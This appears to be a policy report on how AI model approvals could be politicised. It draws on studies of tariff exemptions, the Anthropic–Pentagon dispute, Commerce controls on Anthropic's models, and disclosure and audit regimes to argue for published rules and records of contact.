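Most developers of the largest models are American or Chinese, so nearly all are foreign in Europe. The AI Act gives them the same duties as Mistral, the leading French developer. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document how they built them, give information about them to businesses that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the dangers it finds and report serious incidents. No official has to approve the model before it goes on sale.

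Because these duties are published, a new developer in Seoul can read them, estimate the cost and comply without meeting anyone in Brussels. Its one extra obligation is to appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its documents and deals with regulators. Developers of most open models are exempt. The representative is a fixed cost, so it is a bigger burden for a small foreign company than for Google.

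Contact with the Commission matters where the law leaves room for judgement. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it is above the threshold, and the Commission has to decide whether a developer has reduced a danger enough. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission encouraged developers of the largest models to cooperate informally with its AI Office during training, partly so that they could launch on time. It also promised to place more trust in companies that signed the code of practice. Large developers had privileged opportunities to discuss the code during drafting. Any developer could sign it, but the first list of signers, in August 2025, included no Chinese company.

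Two Italian cases under European privacy law suggest that foreign developers benefit from engaging with regulators. The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. OpenAI held talks with the authority and agreed to explain its use of personal data and let people object to it, and the service returned after four weeks. In January 2025 the same authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after its makers replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The comparison isn't clean, because DeepSeek also stored users' data in China, but a company that refuses to recognise a regulator gives up any chance of negotiating with it.

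### What trade rules require

A foreign developer's government can complain under trade law, mainly through the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The agreement requires members to treat imported products no worse than similar domestic ones and to restrict trade no more than necessary for a legitimate aim. When a member plans a new technical rule that may affect trade and does not follow an international standard, it must normally notify the others and let them comment, as the EU did with its draft AI Act. Where products need testing or approval, members must process foreign applications as promptly as domestic ones, publish the usual processing time or tell applicants how long to expect, and have a way to handle complaints.

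Most of the AI disputes fall outside these rules. The agreement covers goods, and a chatbot that people use over the internet is probably a service, for which a separate treaty binds each country mainly in the sectors it has chosen to open. The strictest duties apply to mandatory requirements, while the American framework is officially voluntary. National security counts as a legitimate aim, and the main trade treaties also let members take measures they consider necessary for their essential security in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. A country that lost a case could appeal to a body that has not had enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019. A government challenging the American framework would also have to establish what the framework contains.

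## Can a government use approval to reward friends and punish critics?

If the framework's terms for clearing an AI model are secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether officials judged the model's risks or its maker's politics. Officials can then make firms support them in return for a valuable permission, which is the reverse of regulatory capture and fits McChesney's theory of rent extraction.

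Officials who use approval to reward friends and punish critics rarely need to make explicit demands. Suppose Alder's chief executive criticises the health minister in a newspaper, and the authority then spends five extra months on Alder's infusion pump. Birch's directors notice the delay, cancel a speech about the minister's budget and donate to the governing party. Nobody has demanded anything from Birch, and Alder can't prove that the delay was a punishment. This works only if officials have discretion and outsiders can't check their reasons.

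### Exemptions from the China tariffs

The most detailed evidence comes from tariff exemptions, which are unrelated to safety. In July 2018 the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods. By September 2019 they covered nearly all of the roughly $550 billion in goods that Americans imported from China each year, at an average rate of about 20 percent. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt a product. The office said it would favour products whose tariffs would seriously harm American interests, products that buyers could not find outside China, and products without strategic importance to China.

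For *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2025), Fotak, Lee and colleagues collected all 52,747 requests and analysed the 7,015 from publicly traded firms with complete records. The office approved 1,022 of these (14.6 percent). The researchers measured a firm's connections by its political action committee's gifts to candidates of each party, its spending on lobbying, and whether it had hired lobbyists who worked for the Trump administration before or afterwards. The gifts and lobbying date from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so firms cannot have been using them to win exemptions.

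The table shows the effect of raising each kind of spending by one standard deviation, a measure of how much firms typically differ. The researchers measured spending relative to each firm's assets, so the middle column shows it in dollars for a firm with $1 billion in assets.

| Extra spending | Amount for a firm with $1 billion in assets | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to Republicans | about $6,000 | up 3.94 percentage points |
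| Gifts to Democrats | about $1,750 | down 3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying | about $10,250 | up 2.15 percentage points |

A dollar given to Democrats lowered a firm's chance of approval about three times as much as a dollar given to Republicans raised it. Firms that hired lobbyists with ties to the administration also had a better chance of approval.

The lobbying result fits the information and exchange channels equally well, but Fotak and colleagues use donations to Democrats to reject the information channel. If political contacts mainly conveyed facts, firms that also gave to the opposition should have done no worse. These firms did worse, and the researchers conclude that officials rewarded supporters and punished their opponents' supporters.

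The estimates for gifts held up in comparisons of firms within the same industry and state, and after accounting for the number of jobs each firm provided. The lobbying estimate was weaker, and chance could explain it when the comparison was limited to firms in the same state. Two other results fit the theory badly. Executives' personal gifts to Democrats made no measurable difference, and firms that gave to Trump's inauguration, perhaps the most direct way to please him, did not have a higher approval rate.

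The donations were also too small to have bought the approvals. For a typical firm in the sample, the extra giving to Republicans came to about $44,000. The researchers estimate that it raised a firm's expected value by about $39 million, since an approval was worth about $51 million and the average applicant filed some 19 requests. The donations more likely showed which side a firm was on, or accompanied other ties that the researchers could not see, such as a senator willing to call on the firm's behalf.

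The official criteria still counted for more than politics. The office almost never exempted products on a list of China's strategic industries. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending it would have approved about 928 requests instead of 1,022. That difference of 94 understates the distortion because the approvals some firms lost offset those that others gained. Investors seem to have understood that political ties helped. When a firm with weaker Republican ties won an exemption, its shares rose about 2 percent over five days, while approvals for better-connected firms hardly changed their share prices.

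During the same presidency, the Commerce Department ran a separate exemption scheme for steel and aluminium tariffs. The department posted requests for public comment, and an inspector general oversaw the scheme. Across 14,671 requests, neither gifts nor lobbying made a difference to approval. Fotak and colleagues credit the oversight, which is plausible, but the department also approved nearly 89 percent of requests, which left officials little chance to grant approval as a favour.

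### Other readings of the same programme

*Trade lobbying works (for big firms)* (Eldes, Lee and Osgood, 2025) also studied the China exemptions, but it included private companies and counted only lobbying about the tariffs. This lobbying raised the chance of approval by 10 to 16 percentage points, from a base of about 13 percent. Small firms gained about 4 points, which could be due to chance, while the largest gained about 45. Firms that owned a subsidiary in China gained almost nothing.

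Eldes and colleagues found no sign of partisan bias. Lobbying worked no better for firms that gave heavily to Republicans, and firms in states that Trump had won comfortably did slightly worse. They think officials wanted to limit the damage to the American economy and took lobbying as a sign that a firm was really suffering.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fotak and colleagues asked whether gifts were associated with approvals, while Eldes and colleagues asked whether gifts made lobbying more effective. Officials could have preferred Republican donors in general without listening more closely to their lobbyists. The size effect would matter even without partisanship, because a process that gives a large lobbying firm ten times the benefit it gives a small one favours incumbents.

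In *Section 301 and politics*, Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg (2024) looked at voters instead of donors. Requests from counties where the Republican vote share was 10 points higher were 10 percent more likely to be approved. Officials may have been rewarding their own voters. But China had aimed its retaliatory tariffs at Republican areas, so officials may also have been helping the places the trade war hurt most.

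### Is this one government's habit?

The tariff data come from a single administration. Fotak and colleagues wrote in a summary for the Cato Institute that they were still obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions the Biden administration had processed. They argue that the result matters anyway, because nothing in the American system stopped an administration that wanted to behave this way.

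The bank rescue of 2008 and 2009 is evidence of favouritism under other presidents. The Treasury's Capital Purchase Program began under George W. Bush and ended under Barack Obama, and it invested $205 billion in 707 institutions. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, searched company filings to learn which of 537 eligible public firms had applied. About 80 percent had, and political connections did not affect who applied. They did affect who got the money:

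- A firm with a director who worked, or had worked, at the Treasury or a banking regulator was 9.1 percentage points more likely to win approval.
- A firm based in the district of a House member on a key finance committee was 6.3 points more likely.
- One standard deviation more lobbying added 7.6 points, and the same increase in campaign gifts added 5.0.

To check whether officials valued some other quality in connected firms, Duchin and Sosyura tested connections that should have been useless, such as gifts to candidates who lost, lobbying of unrelated agencies and links to regulators that had ended before the rescue. These connections had little effect.

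If connections had worked by giving officials better information, the connected firms should have been the better investments after the rescue. Instead, their quarterly share returns fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to those of unconnected firms, and their profitability also declined. The two groups had performed alike before the rescue. Another explanation is that firms that counted on help from Washington took more risks once they had the money.

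In January 2009 the Treasury restricted contacts with lobbyists about applications. The study's main estimates cover the whole programme, so they can't show whether the restriction worked. The study also didn't separate gifts by party, so it is evidence that officials rewarded connections, but not that they punished opponents.

An earlier sign of possible punishment comes from research on government contracts, which Fotak and colleagues cite. After earlier US elections, firms connected to the winning party gained about $270 million in contracts on average, while firms connected to the losing party lost about $77 million. Those losses may reflect the end of favourable treatment rather than punishment. Several governments have favoured connected firms, but so far the direct evidence that officials withheld permissions from the other side's donors comes from only one.

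### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The clearest accusation of government punishment in AI concerns a Defense Department contract with Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, agreed to pay the company up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

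On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dario Amodei and told him that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

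Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, and formally designated it on 3 March. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

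The department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. It chose a rarely used statute over ordinary procurement channels, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment pointed out. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The official justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Amodei, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind.

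The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought the officials' conduct contradicted any real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed declaring Anthropic essential. Immediately after it, the department kept negotiating and told the company "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing sensitive work involving Anthropic's Mythos model.

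The government has done better in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The court cited an active military conflict and the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". According to the text reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), Anthropic's refusal was the impetus for the designation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

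On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

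Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

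The September ruling does not settle why officials acted. Even if their fear was reasonable, it may not have been the reason for their decision, and Lin had evidence about that reason. The department also has a serious argument unrelated to revenge, which is that an army can't let a supplier decide which lawful missions its equipment may perform. That would justify changing suppliers, but it is harder to see why it would justify forbidding a contractor's accountants to use Claude.

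### Was the June order retaliation?

Fifteen weeks after Trump's post, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, links the two events and argues that an administration with a long history of targeting its enemies, and an open legal fight with this company, no longer deserves the benefit of the doubt. Two other facts also support his argument, since the letter barely explained the danger and no other developer lost a model already on sale.

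The argument relies on inferring the motive in June from the motive in February, though a different department acted in June and used a different power. Some parts of the reply to this argument are stronger than others.

The models were exceptionally good at hacking, so any administration would have watched them closely. Conner himself concedes that the action "may have been legitimate". But if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws, the models' hacking ability explains why they drew attention better than it explains how severe the action was.

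The best evidence that the government was not acting on a grudge against Anthropic is that OpenAI also faced restrictions two weeks later. OpenAI had accepted a Pentagon contract that Anthropic would not, and its president was a leading donor to the industry's campaign for light regulation. A government that mainly wanted to reward friends would have let GPT-5.6 launch on time. Officials still treated OpenAI much more gently, with a request and a short delay, while Anthropic got an order that took its models off the market. They may have had good reason for the difference, because Fable was already public and somebody had reported a way round its safeguards.

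The Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days, while the Pentagon's designation was still in force in the autumn. This suggests that Commerce did not share the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. But officials who use controls to extract concessions from a firm would also lift them once they got what they wanted, so the quick settlement counts in the government's favour only if Anthropic's commitments were really about security.

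The White House denies that it approves releases at all. This is the weakest part of the reply, because Lutnick used the word "approve" about Fable.

On this evidence, risk is the better explanation of why officials acted in June. The quarrel may plausibly explain why they acted so harshly, but nobody has produced a document or a witness connecting the two. Conner also warns that unpublished criteria could allow officials to name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and turn down its Democratic counterpart before an election, or to hold back one company's model while clearing a rival in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical. Michael, whose memorandum Lin found thin, is now in charge of the Super Intelligence Force's planned system for reporting jailbreaks.

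### Chip licences for a share of the revenue

In the same industry, officials have openly put a price on a security permission. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell customers in China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier export limits. In July, after Jensen Huang had met Trump, Nvidia said officials had assured it they would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that Huang had bargained him down, a difference of $50 million on every $1 billion of Nvidia's sales.

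In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent share of the sales. The next month he imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, which let the government collect its share as the chips passed through the country on their way to China.

The pattern resembles the incentive that Fotak and colleagues describe, in which an administration puts up a barrier and then gains by removing it. The 15 percent payment did not make the chips any less useful to the Chinese army, so it could not make a dangerous sale safe. If the sale was harmless, the security licence had no purpose. Critics added that US law forbids fees for export licence applications and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

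The administration argued that the H20 was an old chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is a real policy argument, though other experts reject it. The deal shows that senior officials have been willing to negotiate the terms of a national security clearance in person with a chief executive in this industry. It isn't evidence of favouritism between firms, because AMD paid the same rate as Nvidia and the money went to the Treasury, not to a political party.

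### Records that would settle the motive

The government already holds, or could easily make, the records that would separate risk from favour in the decisions about AI models.

| Record | Risk is the likelier motive if | Favour or a grudge is likelier if |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence behind the 12 June letter | Officials assessed the jailbreak in writing before they acted | The assessment came later, or does not exist |
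| Tests of rival models | Officials tried similar jailbreaks on rivals and found them less serious | They tested only Anthropic's models, or found the same weakness elsewhere and did nothing |
| Messages between Commerce, the Pentagon and the White House | They discuss the flaw and how to fix it | They discuss the lawsuits or the company's politics |
| The commitments that ended the controls | They deal with the jailbreak | They cover unrelated matters, such as military contracts or public criticism |
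| Applications to be a trusted partner, including refusals | Choices follow the need to protect important systems | Choices follow donations or party ties |

Anthropic sued in the February dispute, so the government had to submit its file to the court, and Lin could see from the memorandum's date that it came after most of the punishment. In June Anthropic negotiated and got its product back, and it never forced the Commerce Department to produce a file. Fotak and colleagues could detect a bias of a few percentage points without internal documents because they had thousands of decisions to compare. There are too few decisions about AI models for that kind of comparison, so detecting bias depends on the documents.

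## Do published rules and records of contact help?

An agency can make its records public without waiting for a lawsuit. It can publish its criteria before anyone applies and record who meets whom while it decides.

Suppose the authority that clears infusion pumps publishes all its terms, including how it treats pumps that the standard test does not fit. Cedar, the newcomer, can then design its trial around the same requirements as Birch, which removes part of the incumbent's advantage. The reviewers still know Birch better, and Cedar still has to pay for the trial. Dogwood, the Danish firm, no longer depends on meetings it never hears about, or at least learns which rule excludes it. Anyone can also compare this year's fault limit with last year's, so weakening is easier to spot. If Alder passes the test and still waits five extra months after criticising the minister, it can show a judge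 that it met the published terms.

A record of contacts helps Cedar less, because Cedar has few meetings to record. It is mainly useful against favours and weakened standards. Readers can see that Birch met the officials six times in the weeks before the fault limit changed, and if the record includes Birch's arguments, a rival can answer them before the decision. But a log of meetings would not show the donation Birch made after watching what happened to Alder, because the donation required no meeting.

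### Three ways of recording contact

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews other agencies' draft regulations. Under an order that President Clinton signed in 1993, a group that wants to discuss a draft under review can ask OIRA for a meeting. Only the office's head or someone the head has chosen may hold the meeting, and OIRA must invite the agency that wrote the draft. OIRA then records the date, the rule concerned and the names of those present in a public log, and posts any papers the visitors left. The log has no minutes, so a reader could learn that four refinery executives came about a fuel rule, but could find out what they asked for only from any papers they left.

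The Federal Communications Commission makes the visitor do the reporting. In most of its rulemakings, companies may lobby commissioners and staff privately if they follow these steps:

1. A company's lawyer meets or telephones an official and argues about a pending proposal.
2. Within two business days, the company files a memorandum that names everyone present and summarises the arguments and data. A bare list of topics isn't enough.
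3. The commission posts the memorandum in the public file for that proposal, where rivals can read it and reply.
4. About a week before the commissioners vote, a quiet period begins and most lobbying has to stop.

In contested cases between particular parties, the commission generally bans private contact altogether. It exempts discussions of classified information from these rules.

The European Commission makes disclosure a condition of access. An organisation must first join the EU's Transparency Register, where it states its lobbying budget and the laws it wants to influence. Since December 2014, commissioners, their personal advisers and the heads of departments have been allowed to hold planned meetings only with registered groups, and have had to publish each one within two weeks. In 2025 the Commission extended the duty to all its managers and began requiring minutes. Before then,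 the middle managers who run much of the drafting could meet lobbyists without disclosing it.

### Did disclosure change anything?

Most of the evidence shows that these systems made influence visible. In 2011 the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stricter regulation, reviewed a decade of OIRA's log and found that 65 percent of the 5,759 outside participants represented industry and 12 percent represented public interest groups. Haeder and Yackee later used the same log to link business lobbying with changes to rules. The log existed throughout the period they studied, so disclosure didn't end the influence they found, though it may have limited it. Transparency International counted 4,318 meetings in the first months of the European rule, more than three-quarters of them with corporate lobbyists.

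The European rule did affect registration, because groups that wanted meetings now had a reason to sign up. Goldman Sachs, which had long stayed off the voluntary register, joined late in 2014.

Disclosure can also move contact elsewhere. The New York Times reported in 2010 that officials in the Obama White House, which published its visitor logs, often met lobbyists at a nearby coffee shop. OIRA's log covers only the formal review, but congressional auditors found in 2003 that the office could have its greatest effect in informal talks with agencies before that review begins.

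The FCC's disclosure rule has the best chance of changing a decision, because rivals learn what a company argued while they can still respond. Researchers have used the filings to study how firms lobby, but they don't seem to have tested whether the commission's decisions changed after it tightened the rule in 2011.

None of these systems covers the American talks over AI models. OIRA logs meetings about draft regulations, and the framework for frontier models isn't a draft regulation. A log kept by a cabinet secretary's office would record the chief executives' calls that lobbying disclosures miss.

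### The steel and aluminium exclusions

A tariff programme is a harder test, because its officials had published criteria and a public file and still held private talks. In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on imported steel and 10 percent on aluminium. American companies that used the metal could ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that also administers export controls, to exclude a product from the tariffs. BIS could agree if American producers couldn't make the product in sufficient quantity, to a satisfactory quality or within eight weeks, or if national security required the exclusion.

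*Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, describes the procedure. BIS checked each request for errors and posted it online. American producers could object, the applicant could rebut the objection, and the objector could answer the rebuttal. A second Commerce agency, the International Trade Administration (ITA), then judged whether the objector could supply the product, and BIS posted a decision. As designed, this procedure was far more open than anything the government has offered AI developers, and more open than the China tariff exemptions, where gifts to Republicans were associated with approval.

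In October 2019 the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published an alert, *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence*. Its auditors had examined more than 100 meetings and telephone calls between officials and interested companies over 13 months. None had an official record of what the participants discussed, and companies had sometimes planned to raise information that was missing from the public file.

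The auditors also found that, although the rules allowed no appeals, BIS had reconsidered several exclusions it had already approved and posted, at the request of a producer that objected to them. Within days of hearing from an objector, BIS had also changed an internal criterion for screening requests before posting them. The auditors found no sign that other companies knew about the objector's message or had a chance to comment. They expected the change to increase the number of requests that failed the screening, which would benefit domestic producers.

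This is good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of influence over individual cases. The auditors wrote of the "appearance" of improper influence, and they had no evidence that BIS reversed any of the approvals it reconsidered. The change of criterion is the strongest evidence because the request, its timing and the likely beneficiary are consistent with one another.

Fotak and colleagues found that neither gifts nor lobbying affected approval in this programme, and they credited its oversight. Their result is compatible with the auditors' findings because they studied the firms that asked for exclusions, while the suspicious contacts came from an objector. If an objector influenced decisions, the applicants' political ties could still appear irrelevant.

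Objections mattered a great deal. GAO's figures cover decisions up to November 2019:

| Requests decided | Approved when a producer objected | Approved when nobody objected |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 18% | 86% |
| Aluminium | 53% | 93% |

The gap doesn't prove favouritism, since the criteria told officials to refuse a request if an American producer could supply the metal. But Commerce relied on what the companies wrote on their forms and did not verify it. Five companies filed about half of the objections to steel requests and 87 percent of those to aluminium requests. Commerce denied 222 requests even though every objector had stated that it would need more than eight weeks. Officials said that eight weeks wasn't a rigid limit and that they also considered how long the import would take to arrive. A company reading the published rule could not have known how much longer than eight weeks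 officials would allow.

The final audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), examined 115 contested cases, most chosen at random. In 67, ITA had not documented why it believed American supply was sufficient. Senior ITA officials could overrule their staff's draft recommendations without recording a reason. BIS also changed several decisions after posting them, without telling the public. One applicant was denied an exclusion because an objector claimed it could supply the product, but the objector did not reply when the applicant asked for a price.

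ITA also barred its evaluators and technical experts from contacting companies, even to clear up an error on a form. In one case an expert noted that ITA might have recommended approval if the applicant had explained what it would use the steel for. So the people who most needed facts couldn't ask for them, while other department officials took part in off-record meetings. A ban on contact can cut off the information channel and leave the exchange channel open. The FCC avoids this by allowing the conversation and requiring a written account of it.

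The agencies replied that the auditors had relied on a small, dated sample, and that no law required them to record the staff advice behind each decision. Still, in November 2019 BIS adopted a contact rule that required its employees to document and post all communications about the merits of a request, and to send general suggestions to a shared mailbox. The rule was close to the FCC's system, and a comparison of decisions before and after it would have been valuable. The inspector general did not assess how BIS carried out the rule.

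Openness also creates administrative work. Commerce received more than 106,000 requests in 20 months, missed its own time limits on about three-quarters of its decisions and took over a year to decide 841 of them. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023) found that importers had used only a small part of the quantities that BIS approved, so many of the requests may have been unnecessary. AI officials handle a few models a year, so volume is a much smaller problem for them. An earlier GAO follow-up, also titled *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*, recommended that Commerce regularly update its public guidance as its procedures changed. That lesson applies more directly to AI, because rules for a fast-moving technology would need the same upkeep.

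The published criteria did not stop private contact, which moved to matters that the criteria left open, such as the internal screening checklist. But the public file helped the auditors, who could identify an unofficial appeal only because BIS had already posted the decision as final.

### The request to publish the AI framework

The 28 organisations that wrote to President Trump on 9 September asked for published rules. Besides raising concerns about smaller labs, they argued that the government is gaining early access to very powerful technology and the power to limit the public's access to it, and that Congress needs to see the framework while it drafts its own rules. In the organisers' press release, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, Rocco describes the framework as the only federal check on AI models before deployment.

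Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories asked for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", but accepted that officials may have good reason to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. The standards are the hardest part to release. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), those that guide the evaluations are classified.

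In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compared AI with banking, arguing that auditors outside a bank need to understand how regulators define a violation. The comparison is good, but it also supports some secrecy. American bank supervisors publish their rules and the factors behind their ratings, but keep each bank's rating and examination report confidential.

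TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the White House has defended secrecy by arguing that national security tests could contain classified information. A spokesperson added that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone either. The security argument does not cover unclassified rules, so choosing who may read them needs a separate justification.

The government gave its most detailed answer in a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026)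 argued that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the process.

On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index, sent with the reply, that lists a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government is withholding the document under exemptions for classified material, information protected by other statutes, and internal deliberations and legal advice.

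The classification claim is the most plausible if the seven pages contain thresholds or test methods. It is less plausible that every sentence is secret, including anything about whom a developer should contact. The exemption for deliberations normally protects advice that officials receive before they decide, and gives much less protection to a policy they have finished and begun to apply. Officials had also briefed companies on the framework. A judge can read the pages in private and order the government to release whatever doesn't qualify for an exemption.

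The index also lists a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump postponed the signing. If the government ever releases it, researchers could compare it with the order he signed on 2 June. The differences would be the best available evidence on whether the companies' reported calls weakened the text.

Even if a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request succeeded, the records would probably arrive too late to help most developers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. In that time, the government could complete five 30-day reviews of AI models, one after another.

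### What could be public

Some information besides the test questions needs to stay secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train its model to score just below it. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for a model that the public cannot yet buy. An entry in a contact log could reveal an unannounced product, which would interest rivals and investors as well as foreign spies.

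These are reasons to withhold particular facts, and officials can separate them from the procedure. Examination boards do something similar when they publish the syllabus and the dates and lock up the questions. The FCC's exemption for classified information leaves the rest of its contact rule in force. The AI framework could divide like this:

| Part of the review | What officials could publish | What should stay secret, at least for a time |
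|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The kinds of ability that trigger review, the treatment of open and foreign models, and who decides | The classified test and the exact threshold |
| Procedure | Whom to contact, what to submit, and whether a developer's staff lose access to the model | Where and how officials store it |
| Deadlines | The length of each stage | Dates for a model that its maker has not announced |
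| Reasons | The outcome, the type of danger and the type of safeguard | Details that would help someone repeat an attack |
| Trusted partners | The selection criteria and the number of partners in each sector | Names, while the partners are still making repairs |
| Contacts | Who met whom, when, and about which model | Entries on unannounced models until release, and the content of classified briefings |

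Published rules on coverage and procedure would help smaller and foreign developers most, since they could find out whether the rules apply to them without knowing anyone in Washington. Published reasons for decisions would be the most useful for checking claims that standards were weakened or that a developer was punished politically. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable, it could have published a paragraph on the kind of weakness that had worried it and the new safeguard that dealt with it. Attackers would have learned little, since Anthropic had already described the jailbreak in general terms.

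Even with published rules and records of contact, officials could write vague reasons, as Commerce often did with steel, and a broad definition of danger would still let them treat two similar models differently. Companies might also be less frank if they knew rivals would read about their meetings. A log limited to names, dates and models would reduce that risk, but rivals would not know what arguments to answer.

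Another danger is that governments start to disclose less. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, used to share its findings on models with the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a June directive that curbed its public reports. The directive came amid concern that criminals might use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern justifies withholding attack methods, but a short public statement that a model had passed or failed would not reveal them.

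The steel audits also suggest that a log should cover objectors' contacts as well as applicants'. The company that got the screening criterion changed was an objector, so a log of applicants' meetings alone would have missed it. The order against Fable apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon, which sells AI models of its own. In a case like that, a useful log would have to include what officials hear about a model from other companies as well as from its developer.

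## Do independent reviewers, deadlines and appeals help?

Even with a full log of contacts, somebody would have had to judge whether the Fable jailbreak was serious, and neither Amazon nor Anthropic was neutral. An outside tester could have made that judgement, as long as nobody with a stake in the answer chose or paid the tester.

### Auditors that the audited firm pays

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures what the factory releases into the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory picks the firm and pays it. The court that set up the system foresaw this conflict of interest, so it required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and let the regulator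 strike off firms that filed false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these safeguards did not work. A factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), which was less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors probably never took them.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. For the others, four things changed:

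1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

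To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the engineers' reading from the auditor's and divided by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings. For example, an auditor's reading of 80 units of a pollutant scored −0.5 if the engineers found 100 and the standard deviation was 40.

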